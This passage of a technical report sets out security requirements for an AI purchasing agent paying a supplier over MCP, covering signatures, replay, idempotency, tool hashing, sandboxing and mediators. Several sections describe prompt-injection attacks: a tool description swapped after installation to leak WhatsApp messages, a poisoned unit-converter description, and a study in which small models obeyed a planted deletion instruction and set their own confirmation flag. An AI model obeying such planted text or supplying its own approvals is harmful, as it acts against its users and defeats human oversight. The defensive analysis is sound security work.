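Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the supplier's quote and gives a delivery address. The message passes through the company's gateway and the supplier's load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over several servers) before reaching the supplier's agent. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects all three connections, but the gateway and the load balancer each decrypt the message and encrypt it again. An attacker who controls either one can therefore change the address and have the pump delivered elsewhere.

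*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), an IETF standard by Backman, Richer and Sporny, gives this as a reason to sign the message itself (object security) instead of relying on the connection. Requirement CMN-3 in the draft by Reddy and colleagues calls for encryption and integrity protection "in transit". Three separate TLS connections arguably meet that requirement, so a use case that needs more protection must name the two endpoints between which nobody may change the message.

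TLS normally stops an attacker who can only copy encrypted traffic from replaying it, because each connection has its own keys and numbers its records. The exception is early data in TLS 1.3. To save a round trip, a client that has connected before may send a request with its opening message, before the server has contributed anything new to the keys. An attacker can copy that message and send it to another of the provider's servers, and TLS does not guarantee that the second server will detect the replay. The server can refuse such a request with the HTTP status code 425, "Too Early", and the client then repeats it once the connection is fully set up. A use case should allow early data for catalogue searches at most, and never for orders, payments or approvals.

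### Signing a message from end to end

Under RFC 9421, the purchasing agent would sign its acceptance as follows.

1. It hashes the body of the message and puts the result in a header called `Content-Digest`. RFC 9421 has no way to sign the body directly.
2. It chooses which parts of the message the signature will cover.
3. It writes those parts in a standard form, one per line, and ends with a line that lists them and adds the time, a nonce and the name of its key. This text is the signature base.
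4. It signs the signature base and sends the list and the signature in two more headers.
5. The supplier's agent rebuilds the signature base from the message it received and checks the signature. It also hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.

For an acceptance at 13:35 UTC, the signature base might be:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": supplier.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:hash-of-the-body:
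"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1796736900;expires=1796736960;nonce="random-value";keyid="purchasing-agent-key"
```

If the supplier's software skips the second half of step 5, an attacker can replace the body and leave the headers alone, and the signature will still be valid. Each covered part prevents a particular abuse:

| Covered part | What an attacker could do without it |
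|---|---|
| Method and path | Send the message to another operation, such as cancelling an order |
| Host (`@authority`) | Send the message to another supplier that trusts the same key |
| Content digest | Change the delivery address |
| Creation time, expiry time and nonce | Deliver the message late or twice |

Both sides need a standard form because intermediaries may legitimately reorder headers, combine them, or convert the message to another version of HTTP. RFC 9421's rules cancel out such changes in the headers but not in the body, so if a gateway reads the JSON and writes it out again, the digest check can fail even though the meaning is the same. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that would add signatures to MCP, gives the example of a JavaScript program writing `{"a":1}` and a Python program writing `{"a": 1.0}` for the same value.

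Sharif's proposal converts the JSON to the standard form defined in RFC 8785 and signs the result. The signature stays valid if a gateway reformats the JSON or if part of the route doesn't use HTTP. If the gateways leave the body unchanged, RFC 9421 is sufficient, and it is already a standard.

Some JSON is ambiguous even when it is signed. A payment request might contain the field `amount` twice, once with 1840.00 and once with 18400.00. The software that checks the limit might read the first value while the software that pays reads the last. *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026), an individual draft about how agents request actions, requires the receiver to reject duplicate field names before it does anything else.

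"Use RFC 9421" is too weak a requirement, because a signature that covers only the HTTP method would satisfy it. Backman and colleagues require anyone applying the standard to specify which parts of the message the signature must cover, how to find the key, which algorithms are acceptable and which errors to return. The standard also permits signatures made with a shared secret, as does Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*. These work well inside one company, but an arbitrator cannot use them to establish which party wrote an order, because either holder of the secret could have signed it.

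Signatures must also be compulsory. Software that does not recognise Sharif's extension ignores it, which makes adoption easier. But if a receiver accepts unsigned messages, an attacker can remove the signature.

> **INT-1.** On receiving an order, the supplier's agent MUST verify that the order is digitally signed with the purchasing agent's registered key, that the signature covers the method, host, path, content digest, creation time, expiry time and nonce, and that the digest matches the body. If any check fails or the agent cannot complete it, the agent MUST reject the order and return an error that identifies the check.

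A tester can change the address, change both the address and the digest, remove the signature, or sign only the method. The receiver should reject the message in all four cases. It should still accept a message if a gateway has only reordered the headers. The requirement does not protect against a hijacked purchasing agent, which can sign a false address with its own key.

### Five kinds of repetition

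A valid signature shows that a message is unchanged, but not that it is new. Messages and credentials can be replayed in five ways, and each needs its own defence.

| What comes back | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A copied message | Someone finds the payment request in a gateway's log and sends it again. | A nonce and a short expiry time |
| A stolen token | Someone puts the settlement agent's token in new requests. | A token that works only with the agent's key |
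| An old approval | The settlement agent uses the manager's approval for a second payment. | A record of used approvals |
| A message from another task | An acceptance of one quote turns up in the negotiation over another. | The task and recipient in the signed part |
| An honest retry | The reply gets lost, so the agent asks again. | An idempotency key |

A thief who steals a token can write new requests with new nonces, so a nonce does not help. DPoP (RFC 9449) defends against this by tying the token to the agent's key. For each request, the agent signs a proof that contains the HTTP method, the address of the service, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

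A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, so a gateway could still change a payment's details. DPoP therefore complements a message signature rather than replacing it. Sharif contrasts signing every message with a "per-session" DPoP, but DPoP also needs a new proof for every request. The important difference is that the message signature covers the body. The agent may use the same key for the DPoP proof and the message signature.

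Used approvals need their own record, separate from the record of message nonces, because a payment can be repeated in a new message. The manager's approval is valid until 14:10. After the payment at 13:56, a hijacked settlement agent could send a second request for the same €1,840, with a new nonce and its own genuine signature. The action is identical, so its hash would match the approval and GATE-2 would allow the second payment.

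The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the same gap in `requestState`, the sealed block of data that a server can send with a question. Under the protocol's rules, an expiry time and a link to the user and the request do not guarantee single use, so a server that needs single use has to enforce it. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, recommends putting a nonce or similar identifier in the block and recording when the client redeems it. The server then needs durable storage, but only for operations that must not happen twice.

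According to the documentation page *createRequestStateCodec()*, Model Context Protocol's TypeScript library applies no protection unless the developer adds it, for example with the signing function that the page describes. The sample block in the project's release-candidate announcement is ordinary text encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, and contains a step number and three file names. In a real system, a client could edit such a block to skip the confirmation step or substitute other files.

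An attacker can also cause harm by delivering a message in the wrong task. Suppose the company is negotiating with the supplier over two pumps in separate tasks, and the purchasing agent signs a message that says only "accepted" in reply to a €1,840 quote. An attacker at the gateway could hold back this message and deliver it in the other negotiation, where the price is €2,600. Checking the nonce would not reveal the attack, because the supplier never received the original. The signed part should therefore include the task identifier and either the quote number or a hash of the message it answers. It should also name the recipient, since another supplier would not have seen the nonce either.

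### The receiver's check

The payment provider's tool can combine these defences in one procedure. In this example, a message is valid for 60 seconds, and the sender's clock may differ from the tool's clock, `now`, by up to 5 seconds.

1. Parse the request. Refuse it if it is too large or contains a duplicate field name.
2. Find the sender's public key. Check that the signature is valid and covers every required part, and that the digest matches the body.
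3. Check that the request names this tool as the recipient and that the token belongs to the sender's key. Read the customer's identity from the token.
4. Refuse the request unless `created − 5 ≤ now ≤ created + 65`.
5. Look up the combination of sender's key and nonce, and store it if it is new, as one indivisible operation. If it is not new, refuse the request as a replay.
6. Look up the idempotency key among this customer's payments. If it belongs to a payment with other details, refuse the request. If the details are the same, return the recorded result, or report that the payment is still in progress, and stop.
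7. For a new idempotency key, check the token's limits and the approval, including whether the approval is still in force and unused.
8. Store the idempotency key and mark the approval as used, as one indivisible operation. If another request has just done either, go back to step 6.
9. Make the payment, record the result and return it with a signature.

The lookups in steps 5 and 8 must be indivisible because two copies may arrive within a millisecond of each other. If the tool looked up both copies before storing either, both would pass.

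The signature check must come before the nonce check. Otherwise, an attacker without a key could fill the tool's memory with invented nonces. The nonce check should come before any slow lookups. Vandoulas places the replay check twelfth of eighteen steps, after the checks on delegation and revocation, so the receiver repeats those checks for each copy of an old message. Some of them may involve other organisations.

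Sharif also explains why the tool should store the nonce and not a hash of the whole message. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*), and (*r*, *n* − *s*) is equally valid, where *n* is a publicly known constant. Anyone can compute the second pair without the private key and substitute it for the first, which gives the message a different hash but leaves the nonce unchanged.

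> **RPL-1.** The payment provider's tool MUST refuse a request if the request's creation time is more than 5 seconds ahead of the tool's clock or more than 65 seconds behind it, or if the tool has already received a validly signed request with the same nonce from the same key. The tool MUST also refuse the request if it cannot check its record of nonces.

### How much the receiver has to remember

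The tool may receive a message 5 seconds before the time stamped on it, if the sender's clock is fast, and must recognise copies until 65 seconds after that time. It therefore keeps each nonce for up to 70 seconds. At 200 requests a second and 32 bytes per nonce, this requires:

- 60 + 5 + 5 = 70 seconds
- 200 × 70 = 14,000 nonces
- 14,000 × 32 = 448,000 bytes, or about 448 kB

The difficulty is keeping a single record across several servers, not finding enough memory, even though a real store needs more space for expiry times and an index. In the July version of MCP, any request can go to any copy of a server without shared storage, which the Model Context Protocol project presents as an advantage. But if ten copies of the payment tool each keep their own list of nonces, an attacker who gets the same request to all ten can have it accepted ten times.

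The copies therefore need a shared store that can look up and insert a nonce in one operation. This adds a short delay to every request, and the tool has to refuse payments when the store is unavailable. If two data centres kept separate stores and updated each other a second later, both could accept the same nonce in that second.

Alternatively, the load balancer could send all attempts at a payment to the same copy of the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets a tool designate an argument that clients must repeat in an HTTP header. If the tool designates the idempotency key, the load balancer can use it without reading the body. The tool must reject a request if the values in the header and body differ. The operator still needs a way to transfer the records whenever it adds or removes a copy.

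A restart that empties the memory can let an attacker replay messages the tool has already accepted. Suppose the tool restarts at 14:00:00. Before the restart, it may have accepted a message from a sender with a fast clock, stamped as late as 14:00:05, and a copy of that message would pass the time check until 14:01:10. The tool can block such copies by refusing messages stamped 14:00:05 or earlier, which is as safe as refusing everything for 70 seconds and restores service sooner. A sender with an accurate clock then waits about 5 seconds, and one whose clock is 5 seconds slow waits about 10.

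This shortcut does not work for idempotency keys and used approvals, because a legitimate retry may come hours later. The tool should keep both in the same durable database as the payments. It can delete the record of a used approval once that approval expires, but it should keep the idempotency key for as long as anyone might retry the payment.

### How €1,840 goes out twice

Suppose the provider has signatures and nonces but no idempotency keys and no record of used approvals. At 13:56 the settlement agent calls the payment tool, and the provider sends the money. The connection breaks before the reply arrives.

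Earlier versions of MCP let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed, but the July version removed this option. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the client must now issue the request again with a new request number. The tool must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but it cannot recall a payment it has already sent. In that case, the provider's records show a payment while the agent application's records show a failed call.

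The application tells the model that the connection failed, and the model writes a new request. The nonce check would catch the repetition if the application resent exactly the same bytes.

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| MCP request number | 41 | 42 |
| Payee, amount and quote | Account 88, €1,840.00, Q-2291 | Account 88, €1,840.00, Q-2291 |
| Payment reference | Pump P-310, quote Q-2291 | Replacement pump for the plant |
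| Hash of the body | First value | Different value |
| Nonce | New | New |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Result | €1,840 paid | Another €1,840 paid |

The supplier now has €3,680. A record of used approvals would block the second request, but it might only delay the second payment. The settlement agent would still have no evidence that the first payment succeeded, so it would request a new approval. The manager might grant it because the supplier is familiar and the amount is right.

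An idempotency key prevents this only if both requests contain the same key. The result depends on where the key comes from.

| Source of the key | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model | It may invent a new key when it rewrites the request, or reuse an old one for a different purchase. |
| The software that sends the request | Each new call gets a new key. |
| A hash of the whole request | The new payment reference changes the key. |
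| A hash of the payee and amount | Two pumps at the same price look like one payment, so the supplier gets paid for only one. |
| The approval service, once for each step of the task | Every attempt at this payment has the same key. |

The key must therefore belong to the task step, here "pay quote Q-2291", not to a message or an approval. The approval service creates the key when the settlement agent first asks to pay and includes it in the action it signs, so the agent cannot change it. If the agent asks again, the service finds the existing step, returns the same key and checks with the provider before it asks the manager for approval. A deposit and a later payment of the balance are two steps, each with its own key.

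> **IDEM-1.** The approval service MUST assign one idempotency key to each payment step and MUST include that key in every authorisation it signs for the step.

> **IDEM-2.** When the payment provider's tool receives a request with an idempotency key that the same customer has already used, it MUST NOT make another payment. If the payee, amount, currency and quote number all match the earlier request, the tool MUST return the recorded result or state. If any of them differs, it MUST return an error.

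To test these rules, someone cuts the connection after the payment but before the reply, and lets the model write the request again. The provider's accounts should show one payment, and the second reply should report the payment from 13:56. The tester then requests a payment of €1,940 with the same key, which should fail, and two genuine payments of €1,840 with different keys, which should both succeed.

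The tool may also crash after sending the money but before recording the result. The payment then remains "in progress" in the tool's database, and the tool must check with the bank whether the payment went through before retrying. Its request to the bank also needs an idempotency key so that a retry doesn't send the money twice.

The US National Security Agency's security guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that MCP does not enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The July changelog does not add an idempotency key, so a payment tool has to define one as a required argument. MCP's optional extension for long tasks helps in some cases, since the tool can return an identifier that the client uses to request the result later. If the reply containing that identifier is lost, retrying the call could still repeat the action.

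### An approval from 09:00 used at 14:00

Some tasks have to wait after they are approved. Suppose the manager approves a payment at 09:00 on condition that the supplier confirms the pump is in stock, and the confirmation arrives at 14:00. The approval needs a lifetime of at least five hours, but the payment request does not. The settlement agent should write and sign the request at 14:00, with a new nonce and the usual 60-second lifetime.

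Signing the request at 09:00 and giving it a five-hour lifetime would be a mistake, because anyone who obtained the signed request in the morning could send it before the supplier had confirmed anything. If all requests had that lifetime, the tool would also have to store about 3.6 million nonces at 200 requests a second, which is still feasible at about 115 MB.

Over five hours, the manager may change her mind, the quote may lapse, or another agent may pay the invoice. Vandoulas requires the receiver to check permissions and time limits again whenever a task resumes after waiting for approval or an outside event. His draft also requires a new approval for any change to the request, but it makes an approval's expiry time optional, so the use case should make it compulsory.

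> **USE-1.** Immediately before making a payment, the payment provider's tool MUST verify that neither the approval nor the quote has expired, that the approval is still in force, and that no payment with a different idempotency key has used the approval.

The signed approval must include the quote's expiry date so that the tool can check it. Over MCP, the sealed block that the server gives the client should expire quickly, so it is a poor place to store a task for five hours. Körbächer recommends keeping the state on the server if it has to change while the client is away.

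### Results that match their requests

An attacker can replay replies as well as requests. A hijacked gateway might answer a new payment request with a signed "paid €1,840" message from the day before. The supplier would receive no money and would not ship the pump. The gateway could instead replay an old "payment failed" message to prompt the agent to pay again.

Vandoulas's AIDP binds each result to the request that caused it. The agent gives its request a unique identifier, and the component that carries out the action returns a signed result containing that identifier, an identifier for the execution, the status and the time. Before accepting the result, the software around the model checks that the signature is valid, that it trusts the signer, that the identifier matches an outstanding request and that it has not already accepted a final result for that request. Until these checks pass,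 the agent must not start any step that depends on the outcome.

The component must also keep results long enough for an agent to retrieve them after a failed delivery or a restart. At 13:56, the application could then have checked what had happened to its payment instead of letting the model write a new one.

AIDP does not fully prevent the double payment. If the model writes a new request, AIDP gives it a new identifier and treats it as a new action. The draft's idempotency key covers this situation but is optional. AIDP also binds the result to the request less tightly than it could. The result must contain the request's identifier but need not contain a hash of the request's contents, and the draft only recommends that agents sign requests. If a gateway altered an unsigned request, the result would still have the right identifier.

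The signed record in REC-2 closes this gap because it includes the hash of the request. RFC 9421 offers another way to close it, by allowing the signature on a response to cover parts of the request. AIDP is an early proposal from one engineer, and the July version expires in January 2027.

### Tool descriptions that change

An agent chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever can change a description can influence the agent. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server was connected to the same agent as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server offered a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

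Reddy and colleagues require integrity protection for advertised capabilities (B3-8) so that an agent can detect tampering. A signature from the tool's operator would meet this requirement but would not have stopped the attack, because the operator was the attacker. Sharif notes that a signature on a tool shows who wrote the description but does not show that the tool is safe.

Sharif's proposal therefore also has the client store a hash of each tool's definition and compare it every time. This detects the switch even if the new version has a valid signature. The hash has to cover the input format as well as the description, because an attacker can hide instructions in the explanation of an input field. Each tool should have its own hash, since a server may show different callers different sets of tools.

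> **TOOL-1.** The company's gateway MUST store a hash of the name, description and input format of every tool the company has approved, together with the server's address. If a tool is new or its hash has changed, the gateway MUST NOT show the tool to an agent until an authorised member of staff has approved the new version.

A tester can change one word in the tool's description, change only an input field, or offer a tool with the same name from another server. The agent should see none of these versions.

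Harmless updates also change the hash, so reviewers at a company with hundreds of tools could end up approving everything. Showing them only the changed words would help, as would delaying updates to tools that can spend money. The hash cannot reveal a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same. For example, the search tool could start copying the company's queries to a competitor.

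## Specifying the limits on what a tool call can reach

A hash cannot reveal a change in what a tool does, so the company has to set an isolation boundary in advance. This boundary is an enforced limit on the data, credentials, network and other tools that a tool call can reach.

Schott and colleagues describe this boundary in two ways. Under safety, they want it to keep a tool call within the scope that the agent is authorised to use. Under agent-to-tool interaction, they want the call to stay within the tool's declared scope. The tool's supplier writes that declaration, so a tool that declares access to every file on a computer would comply without being isolated at all. If *D* is the set of resources a tool declares and *P* is the set the company permits for the task, a call should reach at most

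*D* ∩ *P*

If the tool needs something outside *P*, the company can choose another tool or deliberately widen *P*.

### Six things to keep apart

How much the company can enforce depends on who runs the tool. Other firms run the search and payment tools, so the company cannot restrict those tools' access to files or the network. It can control what it sends them, which credentials it attaches and what actions their replies may trigger. It has more control over tools on its own servers. Suppose it has installed a data-sheet reader, a small program from an outside developer that extracts pressure ratings from suppliers' PDF files.

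| What to keep apart | Failure in the pump purchase | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files and processes | A malicious PDF takes over the data-sheet reader, which opens the payroll files. | A sandbox |
| Network destinations | The reader sends drawings of the pump room to a stranger's server. | An outbound proxy |
| Credentials | The search tool receives the token for payments. | A credential broker |
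| Other tools and their data | One supplier's confidential quote ends up in a query to the search tool. | A mediator, such as the company's gateway |
| Other users' context | The supplier's server shows the company another customer's prices. | The server that holds the data |
| Instructions and data | A sentence on a product page leads the agent to order a service contract. | The agent application |

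A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks whatever the company has not allowed. The reader would get one PDF, an empty output folder, and limits on memory and running time. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a local MCP server without a sandbox inherits the user's files and the environment of the program that started it. That environment often contains passwords and keys. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends a sandbox for local servers but does not require one. It requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the full startup command and ask for approval. People rarely refuse dangerous commands, so a use case should also require the sandbox.

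An outbound proxy is a server that all of a tool's network traffic must pass through, and it refuses any destination not on a list of allowed ones. The proxy should connect to the exact address it checked, because a domain name may point to a harmless address during the check and to a machine inside the company a moment later. It should also check every redirect. MCP's guidance recommends such proxies for the requests a server-side client makes to find an authorisation server, because a malicious MCP server can supply internal addresses at that point.

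Data can also leak to a permitted destination. If the research sub-agent may send the search tool 40 queries of 500 characters each, a hijacked sub-agent could send out 20,000 characters of company data. If the gateway instead accepts only a part type from a list of 50, a pressure from a list of 100 and one of four voltages, each query is one of 20,000 combinations and can encode about 14 bits. Forty queries can then encode about 570 bits, or 71 bytes. That is too little for a drawing, though it is enough for a password, which the sub-agent has no reason to hold.

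Passwords and tokens belong in a credential broker, a service that attaches credentials to requests so that the agent never handles them. For a search, it would work like this:

1. The agent application sends the broker a search request without a credential.
2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether that agent may use the search tool.
3. It attaches the search tool's token and sends the request only to the address on file for that token.
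4. It removes any copy of the token from the reply before passing the reply on.

A planted instruction cannot make the model reveal a token it has never seen, but a hijacked agent can still get the broker to send any request the agent is allowed to make. The token's scope therefore matters as much as before.

Reddy and colleagues support this separation in two requirements. A1-7 lets an agent use several tools at once, each with its own authentication and authorisation. Under A1-9, the agent shows a tool provider a credential for the requested access without exposing the client's main credentials. Since July, MCP has also required a client to store its own credentials under the authorisation server that issued them and not use them with another (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Two tools that rely on the same authorisation server still need separate tokens, because this rule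 does not separate them.

Only the server that holds other customers' data can keep that data separate. Since July, an MCP server has had to mark its tool lists and the documents it offers as `public` or `private`, which determines whether shared caches may store a copy. If the supplier marks a customer's price list `public` by mistake, a cache could give it to a competitor. A customer might also get into another's shopping basket by guessing the identifier the server issued for it. MCP forbids servers to treat possession of an identifier as authentication. It recommends storing each basket under both its identifier and the customer's verified identity, so that a guessed identifier produces an error.

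### Mediators and the credentials they collect

The company's gateway already saves web pages, hides unapproved tools and can stop payments above a limit. Reddy and colleagues call this kind of component a mediator. Agents send it their requests, and it calls the tool or the other agent for them. It can apply the same access rules, rate limits and logging to every request, and translate between protocols such as MCP and A2A. It can also check whether a request matches the agent's authorisation and whether carrying it out would have unintended or irreversible effects.

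Requirement B5-1 calls for one separate error for risky side effects and another for requests that the mediator could not translate. CMN-4 adds an error for an action outside the delegated scope. None of the 45 requirements covers an exhausted quota, so the last row of the table is this report's addition.

| Error | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope violation (CMN-4) | The research sub-agent tries to pay. | Stop and report it |
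| Validation failure (B5-1) | Accepting a quote would commit the company to a deposit it cannot recover. | Ask for approval |
| Translation failure (B5-1) | The mediator cannot turn a supplier's A2A message into an MCP call. | Use another supported format or report the fault |
| Quota exceeded | The sub-agent has used all 40 searches. | Work with the results it has, or ask for more |

MCP does not yet make these distinctions. The specification has defined only three error codes of its own, for mismatched headers, a missing client capability and an unsupported version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its input and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but an error that means "you may not read this folder" may prompt the model to try another folder. The use case should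 define a code for each refusal and have the agent application, rather than the model, decide whether a retry is allowed.

A mediator that presents credentials for every agent must store those credentials or be able to obtain them. One break-in could then expose the search tool, the suppliers' accounts and the payment tool together, and one crash could stop all purchasing. The mediator also sees the contents of every message. Separate mediators for searches and payments would limit the damage, as would tokens that last only a few minutes. The approval service should keep its signing key out of the mediator's reach, so that an attacker who controls the mediator could connect to the payment tool but could not produce the signed authorisation that PAY-1 requires.

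A mediator that calls the payment tool in its own name can become a confused deputy, like the settlement agent with its shared token. It must therefore use a credential issued for the requesting agent. Reddy and colleagues also let the mediator choose a tool based on a request's content. Planted text could then steer a harmless-looking request to a more powerful tool, so the mediator should choose only among tools the agent is already allowed to use.

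### Poisoned descriptions and leaks between tools

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools together, so a poisoned one can influence how it uses the others. Suppose the company adds a free unit converter whose description includes a request for every supplier's quote "for context". The agent might comply, even though the converter doesn't need the quotes. The gateway's fixed hash from TOOL-1 would detect a later change to the description, but not one that was malicious from the start.

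A strict input format would let the gateway reject any call to the converter that contains more than a number and two units. The gateway also has to distinguish between tools with the same name, because MCP doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the agent might send a confidential query to the wrong one. The gateway should add its own identifier for the server to each tool's name.

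Data can leak between tools even if every tool's description is accurate. In a blog post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) cites a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated this with a calendar invitation and two tools that worked as designed, a calendar server and a tool for running code.

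| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research sub-agent | None beyond the pump's specification | Web pages | Search queries |
| Purchasing agent | Quotes and the budget | Suppliers' messages | Messages to suppliers |

The research sub-agent is fairly safe because it has access to almost nothing worth stealing. The purchasing agent has all three abilities, and it needs them to negotiate. A message from one supplier could cause it to reveal another's price. To prevent this, the company could run a separate negotiating agent for each supplier, with access only to that supplier's messages. Ordinary software would then compare the quotes using fixed fields such as price and delivery date. The company would lose some bargaining power, since an agent could tell a supplier about a rival's lower offer only if the manager decided to disclose it.

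### Annotations, roots and other declarations

A protocol can help enforce these limits by carrying information about each tool. MCP does this mainly through four optional annotations, which the project calls hints.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing. | False |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something. | True |
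| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same input is safe. | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties. | True |

A client should treat a tool without annotations as dangerous, because the defaults are worst-case values. If a tool has annotations, the client still has to decide whether to trust them. During discussion of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The project left that to each client. A company can reasonably use the hints from its own internal servers to decide which calls need approval. For a stranger's server, the project's maintainers state that a guarantee against data theft requires network controls or a sandbox.

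In practice, most clients ignore the hint that a tool is destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source agent applications and development kits. In 39 of them, the hint did not change how the software handled an ordinary tool call by default.

Many tools also lack hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers in MCP's official registry. Overall, 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and gave every one all four hints. Among the other publishers' tools, only 52.8% had any. Across all tools, 3.1% had a hint marking them as destructive.

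A declaration may also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its function differed from its description or if

*E*(actual) ⊄ *E*(declared)

where *E* is the tool's set of side effects. By this measure, 9.93% of the tools were inconsistent. Most of these promised functions that the code did not provide, which is a nuisance more than a danger. Others had effects they did not declare, such as changing files or sending data to an outside server. The researchers used an AI model to make the comparison, so the exact figure depends on its judgement.

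The four hints cannot express a list of permitted servers or a quota. MCP lets developers add such information under a name of their own in a field called `_meta`. For the data-sheet reader, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read_datasheet",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.example/reach": {
      "files": ["the PDF named in the call"],
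      "network": [],
      "credentials": [],
      "max_seconds": 30
    }
  }
}
```

The company's software can read this declaration, compare it with company policy and configure the sandbox to match. Clients from other developers will ignore the field because they do not recognise it. If the declaration is false and the reader tries to contact a server, the sandbox will stop it, which the declaration alone could not do.

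In MCP, a "root" is a folder that the client names as relevant to the server's work. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as informational guidance and notes that the protocol does not make servers stay within them, so they do not provide such a sandbox. The project deprecated roots in the July 2026 version, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* lists low adoption and vague semantics among the reasons. Roots still work, but new software should not use them, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows their removal as early as the first version released on or after 28 July 2027.

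The project advises developers to name folders in a tool's inputs, in resource addresses or in the server's configuration instead of using roots. None of these confines a tool either, so a use case that relies on roots to protect the payroll files needs a sandbox, whichever version of MCP it uses.

### What surveys of MCP servers found

A larger share of tool use can now cause damage than when MCP was new. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that directly change something outside the agent grew from 27% to 65% of tool use.

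Several research groups have looked for weaknesses in these servers. Padilla tested live servers in July 2026. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined public vulnerability records. Yao and colleagues studied how servers protect destructive tools, those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

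| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 code repositories from the official registry | An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval: 82–95%). |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% did not use OAuth, and the tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. |
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers | 9.93% of descriptions did not match the code. |
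| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 public vulnerability records | 24 were confirmed MCP vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity. |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | Vulnerability records for open-source servers | The collection contains 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. |

The types of vulnerability matter more for isolation than the totals. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), most cases involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. In command injection, a tool runs part of its input as a system command. In path traversal, the input leads the tool to a file outside the intended folder. Remote code execution lets an outsider run programs on the server. A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from these faults, although it does not remove them. For example, an attacker who takes over the data-sheet reader gets only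 one PDF.

Padilla's 91.8% may overstate the risk, because a server that offers public information may not need a login, and a server without OAuth may check an API key instead. More worryingly, the confirmed servers in his study offered 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. Some of his evidence is indirect. He inferred that one server had tried to reach a cloud provider's internal credential service because its reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server attempted the connection, but not that anyone could have obtained credentials.

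Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers he had confirmed in one round were gone three days later. He attributes this to rapid deployment without security reviews, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern. Either way, a company should not assume that an address it approved last month still belongs to the same tool.

Yao and colleagues then paired 269 destructive tools with 25 agent applications, since either the server or the application could request human approval before a destructive call. In 60.7% of the pairs, neither enforced approval by default. Server developers often expected the application to request it, while many applications left that to someone else.

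They also ran a test in which a note-taking tool returned text with a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four of the five low-cost AI models carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 combined runs, and the fifth never did in 240. Some versions of the tool required a confirmation flag, but the model could set it. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models set it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts. The models were small and the test server was harmless, so the rates do not predict how a leading model would behave, but they do show that a confirmation the model can supply does not limit what a tool call can reach.

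If every application asked about all tools except those annotated as read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which someone had to answer would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Given how people respond to frequent prompts, it is better to restrict what most tools can reach and ask only about the few that need it.

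### Tracking where data came from

Sandboxes and proxies restrict the tool, but the company also has to restrict what the tool's replies can cause, because the model cannot reliably separate data from instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which does this with ordinary software and two separate AI models. For the pump, it would work as follows.

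1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: search for pumps, extract the prices, choose the cheapest that fits, ask for approval, pay.
2. A second model reads the web pages and extracts the values that the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the company's rules.

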